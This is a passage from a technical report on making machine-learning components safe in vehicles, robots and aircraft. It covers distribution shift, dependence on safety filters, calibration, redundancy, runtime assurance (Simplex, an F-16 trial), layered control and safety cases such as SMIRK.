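| Photos like the training set | 84% | 90% |
| Half usual, half unusual | 84% | 71% |

The second classifier looks better until the mix of backgrounds changes. Adversarial training can make a model rely more on whichever is easier to recognise, the bird or the background. If bird and background are only moderately linked, one common form of adversarial training reduces reliance on the background in a wide range of cases. The analysis covers linear classifiers and the experiments use artificial data, so the exact conditions may differ for deep networks.

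Another family of methods trains a model to do well across a range of possible data distributions. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proves bounds on the resulting error. Stronger robustness settings make the model less sensitive to a shift but also add a drawback, so the strongest setting is not necessarily the best.

### Protected parts can weaken

In *Robustness and complexity*, the evolutionary biologist Frank (2023) argues that the better a system protects itself from the failure of its parts, the more those parts tend to decay. Suppose a species evolves an extra defence against cancer. Losing one of its older defences now does less harm, so natural selection removes fewer of the mutations that damage them. Over many generations, the older defences weaken and the species comes to depend on the new one.

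Frank acknowledges that compelling examples in biology are hard to find, and takes his best one from computer storage. Disk drives used to be expensive, partly because they had to be reliable. Engineers then spread partly duplicated data over an array of disks, so that one failed disk no longer destroyed any data. This let them build a reliable array from cheaper disks that fail more often and shouldn't be relied on individually.

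This argument applies only if something pushes the parts to work well and the protection weakens that push. In a company, the push might come from training, budgets or daily practice. A model with fixed parameters can't decay this way, but its next version can be worse if a safeguard hides the model's mistakes from the people who retrain it.

Robots that learn behind a *safety filter* show a similar effect. The filter is a program that checks each action the robot proposes and replaces unsafe ones with the nearest safe action. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts:

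| How the robot trained | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty for unsafe proposals | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter off, the robot that had trained with it did worse than one that had never had any protection. It had failed to acquire a skill, rather than losing one as in Frank's argument, because the filter prevented the collisions it would have learned from. The penalty supplied the missing feedback. Adding the filter to the penalty improved success by only 0.8 percentage points, though the improvement grew to about 4 points in a version with random disturbances to the robot's movement.

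In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence. Their robot learned to reach its goal behind a filter, then drove through the obstacle once the filter was off. A penalty alone did not fix this in their experiment, but gradually withdrawing the filter during training did. Engineers therefore can't assume that a remedy from one study will work for their own robot.

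Dependence on a filter does no harm if the filter is always present, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training*. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in use so that the robot learns to avoid actions the filter would override. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a permanent filter need not lower the best performance a robot can safely achieve. But a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that a robot trained with a filter may come to rely on it.

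How much this matters depends on how often the filter is missing. If it is off in a random 1 per cent of runs, the filter-only robot in Yang and colleagues' experiment would fail in 1.8 per cent of all runs instead of 1.2. The robot that also had the penalty would fail in 1.06 per cent instead of 1.0. However, the outages may not be random, because a fault in a shared camera can affect the robot and its filter together. Any layered design in which one part can override another has to allow for such common-cause failures.

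The evidence on how using AI affects people's own skills is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After they began using AI to detect growths, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent. The study compared the periods before and after AI was introduced and had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall.

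Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. These are the shares of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
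| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The researchers found no significant difference between the first and last periods in either group. But their margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The endoscopists also did only about 130 examinations each with AI, so the trial can't rule out a decline after years of use.

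AI can help people learn. In a small study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better unaided than those who had trained without it.

### Checking a change before release

Suppose the update team retrains the emergency brake's pedestrian detector with many more images of rain. To find out what this costs, the team should compare the old and new versions in each condition separately, including conditions that neither version was designed for. The results might be:

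| Condition | Share of driving | Old version misses | New version misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 70% | 1% | 1% |
| Rain | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Unlit roads | 9% | 3% | 4% |
| Snow (outside the design set) | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| Average | | 1.85% | 1.60% |

The average improves because rain is common and snow is rare. In a winter month with 50 per cent dry daylight, 10 per cent rain, 20 per cent unlit roads and 20 per cent snow, the old version would miss 3.1 per cent of pedestrians and the new one 4.3 per cent. The team could add images of snow and retrain, or release the new version only where it rarely snows. In minutes, they can recalculate the average with different shares of each condition to see how far conditions can change before the new version misses more pedestrians than the old one.

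The test sets must be large enough to detect such differences. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in misses from 3 to 4 per cent, the team needs about 5,300 independent test cases for each version. For a rise from 8 to 14 per cent, about 420 for each version are enough. As with the requirements, an independent team should choose some of the extra conditions. Some tests should also combine conditions, such as snow on an unlit road.

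The team should compare miss rates as well as how much they rise. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which tests models that predict the paths of vehicles and pedestrians, points out that a weak model's performance may drop little under a shift because it was already poor. A detector that misses 20 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 22 per cent in snow has a smaller rise than one that goes from 1 to 8 per cent, but it is much more dangerous in both conditions.

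If the change affects a feedback loop, engineers should test it with disturbances at many frequencies, including frequencies between those that caused trouble before. For the drone, that means trying three-second gusts as well as five-second ones.

Parts that a safeguard protects should also be tested without it, and the Norwegian trial is a good model for this. To find out whether drivers come to rely on the emergency brake, the manufacturer could use a driving simulator to measure how soon they brake for a pedestrian before they first use the system, while they use it, and after a year of use, with it switched off. It should test the detector and any program that corrects its output in the same way, using recorded drives so that nobody is at risk. If a part performs badly without the safeguard, the manufacturer can train it or its users to work without one. Otherwise it has to treat the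 safeguard as permanent, list the safeguard's failure as a cause of hazards, and provide a fallback for that failure.

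## Designing a system that tolerates the model's errors

More training images would reduce the emergency brake's misses in snow but not eliminate them. In finding 3-1, the National Academies committee gives two reasons why learned components have significant error rates. Sensors capture only part of a scene, as when a van hides a pedestrian, and the components are statistical, so they sometimes err even when the view is clear. In finding 3-2, the committee concludes that decisions based on such components always involve uncertainty, so the system must act to reduce it or to limit the harm if the model is wrong.

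Engineers can add a second component that fails in different cases, add a checked backup that takes over near a safety limit, make the system more cautious when the model is uncertain, or restrict how errors spread between components. Cautious behaviour in particular depends on the model outputting an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

### Calibrated uncertainty

In finding 3-5, the committee calls for learned components to provide calibrated representations of their uncertainty. A detector is *calibrated* if the probabilities it gives for an object being present match how often the object is present. If it gives each of 10,000 images a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a pedestrian, about 50 of them should contain one.

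Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as harmful as braking hard when no one is there. If the probability of a pedestrian is *p*, not braking does 1,000*p* units of harm on average and braking does 1 − *p*, so the car should brake whenever *p* is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If the detector reports 0.05 per cent when the true probability is 0.5 per cent, the car doesn't brake, and the expected harm is 5 units instead of about 1. This can happen even if the detector ranks every image correctly by risk.

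To calibrate a model, engineers compare its scores with the correct answers on examples not used to train it. For a yes-or-no output, they can convert each score *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)), choosing *a* and *b* to fit the examples. This method, called Platt scaling, needs little data because it adjusts only two numbers, but the data must resemble the conditions of use. Sometimes the system can keep adjusting the calibration as it runs, because the correct answers soon become available. For example, after a car predicts where a cyclist will go, its sensors record the cyclist's actual path within seconds.

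Another method, *conformal prediction*, produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. Engineers measure how badly the model's output fits the correct label for each of, say, 1,000 images, and find the level of misfit that 99 per cent of the images stay below. For a new image, the set includes every label whose misfit is below that level. A clear photo of a squirrel might produce one label and a blurred photo five, so a large set suggests that the model is uncertain.

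The 99 per cent is an average over all cases. If 5 per cent of driving is at night, a model whose sets contain the truth 99.9 per cent of the time by day but only 82 per cent at night still averages 99 per cent. Engineers should therefore check calibration within each scenario. They also need to check accuracy, because a detector that gives every image a 1 per cent chance of containing a pedestrian is perfectly calibrated if 1 per cent of images contain one, but it is useless for finding them. For more complex outputs, such as the future paths of everyone at a junction, the National Academies committee found no general method for representing or calibrating uncertainty.

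### Redundancy and shared causes

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 0.001 × 0.001 of pedestrians, or 1 in a million. But if a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as glare, those shared misses alone affect 0.1 × 0.001 of pedestrians, or 1 in 10,000. The remaining misses, if independent, coincide for fewer than 1 pedestrian in a million, so they add little to the total.

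| Share of misses with a shared cause | Two detectors both miss | Three detectors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If detectors have 10 per cent of their failures in common, a third detector adds almost nothing to two, while cutting that share to 1 per cent makes the two about nine times better. Money for redundancy is therefore usually better spent on making the detectors different than on adding more.

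Learned models share many causes of failure. They may receive the same image, or learn from the same photos, with the same gaps and wrong labels. Training also tends to sacrifice accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones, so two models trained on similar data do poorly on similar rare cases. They can also learn the same spurious correlation, such as between waterbirds and watery backgrounds.

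Even models that share nothing can make errors on the same cases, because some cases are hard for any detector. Suppose 1 per cent of pedestrians are hard to see, and each of two detectors misses 9 per cent of those and 0.01 per cent of the rest. Each detector then misses about 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss the same pedestrian about 0.01 × 0.09² of the time, or once in 12,000. That is about 80 times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

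Engineers can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same test cases. If each detector misses 100 of 100,000 pedestrians, they would share 0.1 misses on average if their errors were independent. If they share 10, that is a tenth of each detector's misses. Engineers should measure the overlap separately for each scenario, as with calibration.

Conventional software has the same problem. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern about common-cause failure in nuclear plants' digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A car could combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses and so works in the dark. But thick fog impairs both, and both may rely on one power supply or one program that merges their data.

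Redundancy also affects false alarms. If each detector raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of trips, a car that brakes when either of two detectors is triggered will brake needlessly on about 2 per cent of trips. Requiring two of three detectors to agree would cut this to 0.03 per cent if the false alarms are independent. But the car would then miss 3 pedestrians in a million, compared with 1 in a billion if any of the three could trigger the brakes.

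### Runtime assurance

With *runtime assurance*, engineers don't try to prove that the complex controller is safe. They build a simpler controller that they can check, and let it take over when the complex one nears a safety limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on critical systems and update software while a system ran. It has three parts:

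- A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system.
- A backup controller can keep the system safe and is simple enough to verify.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in control.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the same job as the main controller. For example, a robotaxi's backup doesn't need to reach the passenger's destination if it can bring the car to a safe stop.

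The monitor must switch while the backup can still prevent harm. Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a fallen tree at 20 metres a second, and its backup is full braking. With the same brakes as in the earlier pedestrian example, the car needs 31 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the learned controller could accelerate for a tenth of a second before the next check. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would cover another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres a second, which raises the total to about 34 metres. If the monitor switches when the car is 30 metres away, the backup can no longer avoid the tree. On a wet road, where the brakes might achieve only half the deceleration, the monitor has to switch when the car is more than 60 metres away.

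The monitor can also return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. The condition for switching back should be stricter than the condition for taking over. Otherwise the car could brake slightly, hand back control, speed up and brake again.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, set out what engineers must establish to guarantee safety:

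1. Whenever the monitor approves an action, that action is safe.
2. From every state in a defined safe set, the backup has a safe action that keeps the system in the set, and the system starts there.
3. The conditions assumed in the first two points hold during use, for example that the brakes work.

Each step then begins and ends in the safe set, whatever the learned controller proposes. The method is attractive mainly because engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network, though they still have to prove a lot about everything else. The third point can fail without warning if the road is wetter than they assumed.

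### When the model's eyes are the problem

A monitor that gets its obstacle data from the neural network can't catch the obstacles that the network misses. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, therefore uses a separate lidar program based on geometry. The program provably detects any obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program.

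This formula implies a speed limit. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The lidar program is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.5 metres high from 30 metres away, and a car with the brakes described above can stop within that distance from 19.6 metres a second (44 miles an hour). For an obstacle 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed detection distance is 10 metres and the highest safe speed is about 23 miles an hour. A company that wants protection against smaller obstacles has to buy a better sensor or drive more slowly.

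The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car, so it excludes a pedestrian who steps into the road. It also assumes that no sensor fails. And because the program has no data on where the lanes are, it may create a hazard by bringing the car to a needless full stop for an obstacle in the next lane.

Bansal and colleagues reduce them in two ways. When the monitor rejects a plan, it first sends the learned controller the limit that the plan broke and requests another plan, and it brakes only if the second plan also fails. The safety program may also use the learned model's estimate of where the lanes are, so that it can ignore obstacles well outside the car's path. Safety designs normally forbid using unverified outputs in this way.

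They prove that this keeps the original guarantee if the borrowed output neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. If only the obstacle detector fails, the car is still safe. If both the lanes and the obstacles are wrong, neither design guarantees anything, but the new one is riskier. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error alone causes an unsafe plan, *f*₂ the same for an obstacle error, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety program. With values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of an unsafe plan when both are wrong is:

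| Design | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No safety program | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.9 |
| Safety program that ignores lanes | *f*₁ | 0.5 |
| Safety program that uses lanes | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.7 |

How often both outputs are wrong at the same time is therefore crucial. In the researchers' test system, one learned model estimates lanes and detects obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output depends on the other, which satisfies the proof's condition, but glare or a dirty lens could make both wrong at once. The condition covers only how information flows between programs, so engineers still have to measure how often the errors coincide.

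### A trial on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report a test of runtime assurance on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their program, Guardrails, blends two commands instead of switching between them. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest margin *h* to any limit along the way. It then sends the aircraft

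(1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

The constant *β* sets how early the program begins to intervene. Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the region where the turn can still keep the aircraft safe, *λ* is 1 and the backup has full control.

Over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The program completed all 14 planned tests. In one, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above that range and then dive below it.

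In another, it limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. The measured load exceeded these limits by fractions of a g. The safety proof relies on a simplified model in which this overshoot cannot happen, so it did not hold exactly for the aircraft. Engineers can allow for this by programming a limit somewhat inside the real one, but they need flight data to choose the margin.

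The fourteen successes are encouraging evidence that the method works on a real, fast aircraft, but the failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, by the same reasoning as for the 299 braking tests. A human was also flying the aircraft in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a neural network flying the same type of aircraft, with runtime assurance steering it away from another plane, but only in simulation. The proof doesn't depend on who gives the commands, but a learned controller flying for thousands of hours would reach many situations that a test pilot didn't try in two weeks.

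### Slow down, look again, ask or stop

Runtime assurance needs a limit that engineers can define in advance. Often the system simply doesn't know what it is looking at, and several cautious responses are available:

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The car needs more time or a shorter stopping distance | Faster traffic hits it from behind |
| Gather information | A closer view, more light or another sensor could settle the question | The answer comes too late |
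| Ask a person | The person has time to understand the situation | Nobody answers, or many cars ask at once |
| Stop | The car can reach a safe place | It blocks an ambulance or a busy lane |

The first two work well together. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should give it a very wide margin. At 20 metres a second, the car with the brakes described above has to decide by the time it is 31 metres from the object. At 10 metres a second, it can wait until it is about 9 metres away, where the object appears more than three times as large in the camera image.

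Handing control to a person takes longer than designers tend to assume. Suppose a driver who has been reading needs 8 seconds to look up, understand the scene and act. At 20 metres a second, the car travels 160 metres in that time, so a warning about an object 100 metres away is too late. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) treats timely warning as a basic requirement, and its monitor predicts violations so that a test pilot has time to abort a manoeuvre. The system also needs a fallback that it can carry out alone, in case the warning is shorter than the person's reaction time or nobody responds.

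Stopping can cause harm, although it looks like the safest choice and many designs treat it as the last resort. The taxi in the one-lane street stopped and delayed an ambulance, as did robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout. Aircraft can't stop in flight, so the F-16's backup maneuver is a turn.

Suppose a robotaxi loses its main camera on a freeway but still has radar and a second camera. If it stops in its lane, the chance that another vehicle hits it is 1 in 10,000 per minute, or about 1 in 500 over the 20 minutes a recovery crew takes to arrive. If it drives slowly to the shoulder instead, the risk is 1 in 5,000 during the minute of driving and 1 in 10,000 over the whole wait. The total is about 1 in 3,300, almost seven times lower than the risk of stopping in the lane.

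This calculation reverses if the fault that disabled the main camera also disabled the other sensors. Engineers should therefore rank the fallbacks, such as leaving at the next exit, pulling onto the shoulder and stopping in the lane, and state which sensors and actuators each one requires. The car then uses the highest-ranked fallback that its remaining equipment allows.

### Layered control

These defences have to fit into the rest of the system, and engineers disagree about how closely its components should be connected. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, argue for layers with well-defined interfaces. Robots, power grids and the human nervous system, they observe, all have a similar structure:

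- A decision layer slowly chooses goals, such as which street a taxi should take.
- A planning layer turns each goal into a path.
- A feedback layer makes fast, simple corrections to keep the vehicle on that path.

The planning layer passes a path to the feedback layer, which reports how far the vehicle has strayed from it. Each layer can use a simplified model of the one below.

The authors' main argument is that no single layer can be both fast and precise, but a combination can be nearly as good as if one could. They model steering a bicycle with two kinds of disturbance, bumps that come without warning and turns that the rider can see ahead. Suppose each disturbance pushes the bicycle off course by at most 1 unit per time step, and that an error neither grows nor fades by itself. If commands take *T* steps to arrive and carry *R* bits of information, the worst error from bumps is *T*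 + 1/(2^*R* − 1). The worst error from turns is only 1/(2^*R* − 1), provided that the rider sees them at least *T* steps ahead. For a fast, coarse loop with *T* = 1 and *R* = 1, and a slow, precise one with *T* = 5 and *R* = 5, the results are:

| | Bumps | Turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast loop for both | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slow loop for both | 5.03 | 0.03 | 5.06 |
| Fast for bumps, slow for turns | 2 | 0.03 | 2.03 |

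Human anatomy fits this division. The optic nerve, which carries the detailed view ahead, has about a million thin, slow fibres, while the nerve for balance has about 20,000 thicker, faster ones.

A layered design offers places to check a learned component's output. In one test that Matni and colleagues describe, engineers added a safety filter to the cruise control of a full-size truck. The truck kept a safe distance with the filter, but without it the cruise control broke the following-distance rule and the run ended in a collision. The supporting proof requires the feedback layer to correct its errors faster than the filter lets the truck approach the limit. The theory also mostly assumes an accurate model of the vehicle, and Matni and colleagues call handling uncertainty across layers an important open problem.

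A check at one layer doesn't catch errors at another. In the simulations reported in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitoring only the vehicle's movements did not protect it from faulty commands about where to go. A taxi could drive smoothly and avoid collisions but still enter a closed ramp. The layer that decides where to go needs its own check, for example against a map of closures.

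### A robot that did better with more connections

Li, Zenkri and colleagues (2024) take nearly the opposite view in *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems*. They argue that simple interfaces protect software from programmers' mistakes but leave a robot poorly equipped for an unpredictable world. In living things, parts exchange a lot of information and adjust to one another. They call such links *active interconnections*, because each one changes what it passes on according to the state of the components it joins.

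They tested the idea on a lockbox, a wooden wall of sliding and turning handles in which some handles lock others. A robot arm with a soft hand and a wrist camera had to open a target handle within 20 attempts at moving a handle. The team started with the fewest links that could do the task and added more, leaving the main components largely unchanged. Each version had 10 trials on a lockbox with four handles:

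| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Fewest links | 3 of 10 |
| Plus a link that moves the camera to get a better view of each handle | 9 of 10 |
| Plus links that choose which handle to try next and reuse earlier movements | 10 of 10 |

The last version also needed fewer attempts. It solved the box within 10 attempts in 9 trials, compared with 2 trials for the version that had only the camera link. It then solved the box in all 10 trials with a fifth handle and all 10 with the robot in different positions, and it still worked with up to two fingers disabled.

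The rise from 3 to 9 successes is unlikely to be luck, since a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, but the rise from 9 to 10 could easily be. Most of the gain therefore came from one link, which let the robot move its camera when its estimate of a handle's position was poor. This is a good example of acting to reduce uncertainty, as recommended in finding 3-2, and engineers could build it with a simple interface through which the planner requests a better view. Reusing earlier movements made little difference. In simulation, where the robot always gripped the handles correctly, even the version with the fewest links solved every box, and the extra links only reduced the number of attempts.

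The experiment also didn't test what happens when a component sends wrong information to the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that modular designs keep errors within one component and make them easier to find. Dense connections reduce these advantages. Three components have at most 3 pairs to test together, but ten have up to 45, and a new version of one component can disrupt any of the other nine.

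The two positions are closer than they look, because layered systems can also have a lot of feedback. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) includes a statement by Doyle that the brain needs massive internal feedback from its motor areas to overcome the delays in its nerves. Safety depends on which components the feedback links connect.

Rich connections suit the components that perform the system's main task, especially when the surroundings vary a lot, one team understands all the components, and a failed attempt does little harm, as when a robot fumbles a handle and can try again. Narrow interfaces suit components that come from different suppliers or change often. They matter most for the backup and its monitor, because every extra link to those is another way for the model's errors to reach them. In the car with the emergency brake, the camera, pedestrian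 detector and movement tracker could share information freely, but a backup that brakes for large obstacles should have its own radar and accept as little as possible from the rest of the system.

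## Arguing that the system is safe and keeping the argument true

A backup brake with its own radar makes a car safer, but someone still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. To justify that decision, the manufacturer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of many smaller arguments. One of them, for the emergency brake, might have these parts:

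- **Claim:** At 45 miles an hour on unlit roads, the car starts full braking at least 33 metres before a pedestrian in dark clothes in at least 99 per cent of approaches.
- **Evidence:** The car did so in all of 299 staged approaches.
- **Reasoning:** If the true rate were below 99 per cent, 299 successes in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.
- **Assumption:** The detector picks up real pedestrians as early as it picks up the dummy.
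- **Doubt:** The dummy never pushes a bicycle, and the detector may pick up people with bicycles later.

If the doubt is justified, the argument fails even though the test results are correct. The engineers can test a dummy with a bicycle, or narrow the claim to people on foot with nothing beside them. If they narrow the claim, another part of the safety case has to cover the people it leaves out.

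Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a whole safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. They argue that claims about learned components must be probabilistic. They start from a risk society already tolerates, such as the risk from human operators, and use a fault tree to divide it among the components. Any independence assumed in the fault tree is then also an assumption of the safety case.

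### A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

Borg and colleagues published the complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A novelty detector then rejects anything too unlike the training images, and fixed rules check that the result is physically possible. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

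The domain is deliberately small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the method the team followed, AMLAS from the University of York, called for 34 separate items of evidence and argument. Engineers who had not built the model tested it on 208,884 images that its developers had never used:

| | Limit in the requirements | Neural network alone | With the novelty detector |
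|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The neural network alone raised too many false alarms. The novelty detector solved that problem but multiplied the misses by almost 18.

The last row is a problem for the safety case. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the published results use a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK's rate of 2.3 per cent exceeds the written limit, yet the testers concluded that it met every requirement.

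The averages also obscure differences between pedestrians. The pedestrians in the test images are a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Adding the novelty detector raised the misses for the worker from 54 to 2,600, out of about 69,000 images, but for the woman only from 74 to 87. The training images included no construction workers, so the novelty detector probably treated the worker's clothes as a sign that he wasn't a pedestrian. Such an error can last for the whole encounter, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show.

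The team also ran the whole system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, someone 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car barely slowed before the impact. SMIRK's main requirement is only to brake when a collision is imminent, so neither collision violates it. Readers of any safety case should therefore check what its top claim covers.

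Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Every pedestrian in the simulator had the same radar signature, and the only other objects were simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The system found only 78 per cent of pedestrians who were partly outside the image. The novelty detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, which makes the work harder to assess.

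### What testing can establish

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a robotaxi causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years. If people die during the test, it takes longer:

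| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |

A car that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. A car whose true death rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74 per cent chance.

The formula also requires independent trials. SMIRK's 208,884 test images show only three people, so *n* is closer to 3 than to 208,884 when estimating how well the detector copes with a new person's appearance. Even if the detector had handled all three perfectly, its failure rate for new people could be as high as 63 per cent.

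Companies can save time by counting near misses, which are more common than deaths. Showing fewer than one near miss per 100,000 miles takes only 300,000 miles. But near misses are evidence about deaths only if the ratio between the two stays the same, and a new version of the system could change it, for example by braking earlier for adults but detecting fewer children. Simulating miles also saves time, but Borg and colleagues report from earlier work that very similar tests in two simulators can give considerably different results.

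### Why changes weaken the evidence

Test miles are evidence about one version of a model in one set of conditions. If the company with 1,000 cars updates its model every month, each version drives about 4.2 million miles. If no one dies, those miles alone show only that the death rate is below about 72 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, the company has to argue that the miles driven by earlier versions still count. It can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and study every case where they differ, but this covers only the recorded situations.

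Some changes come from a supplier. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave GPT-4, an older language model, the same radiology exam questions several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5 per cent of the time. A hospital that relies on such a service needs a contract that keeps the model version unchanged, or must repeat its tests regularly.

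A new environment can weaken the evidence just as much. Dong and colleagues base their estimates on the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. If that profile changes, for example because taxis do more of their driving at night, the measured failure rate no longer applies. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81 per cent of which were less accurate on data from outside their original setting. For nearly a quarter of the algorithms, AUROC fell by at least 0.1. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

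### Shortcuts and assumptions that nobody can check

A model can also pass its tests for the wrong reason, like the waterbird classifier that relied on the background. The National Academies committee gives the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

In finding 3-6, the committee calls for tests that detect such spurious correlations. Engineers can change the background of an image while keeping the animal the same. If a model mistakes 3 per cent of dogs for bears when the background is grass, but 40 per cent of the same dogs when it is snow, the model is relying on the snow. Engineers can also use explanation tools that highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer. The committee concludes that both kinds of test need to improve.

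Finding 3-7 concerns assumptions that engineers cannot check before release. Novelty detectors and domain detectors work only if the training data vary in every important way that unfamiliar inputs will differ. SMIRK's testers could discover the problem with the construction worker because the test data included one. Nobody can run that test for a kind of person or object that no one has thought of. A safety case should therefore list this assumption and name someone who will look for evidence against it once the system is in use.

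In finding 3-8, the committee concludes that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. It wants engineers to redesign these components so that they keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their domain. That is the right goal, but verifying that accuracy takes a lot of testing. Covering the 720 combinations of lane closures, weather, light, traffic and road layout described earlier would take 215,280 failure-free tests to show only 99 per cent reliability in each.

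Engineers also need assurance about the cases between the ones they tested. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes comparing the model with a straight line between neighbouring training examples. For a model *f* and two examples *x*₁ and *x*₂, engineers look for the largest value of

|*f*(*αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂) − (*αf*(*x*₁) + (1 − *α*)*f*(*x*₂))|, with *α* between 0 and 1

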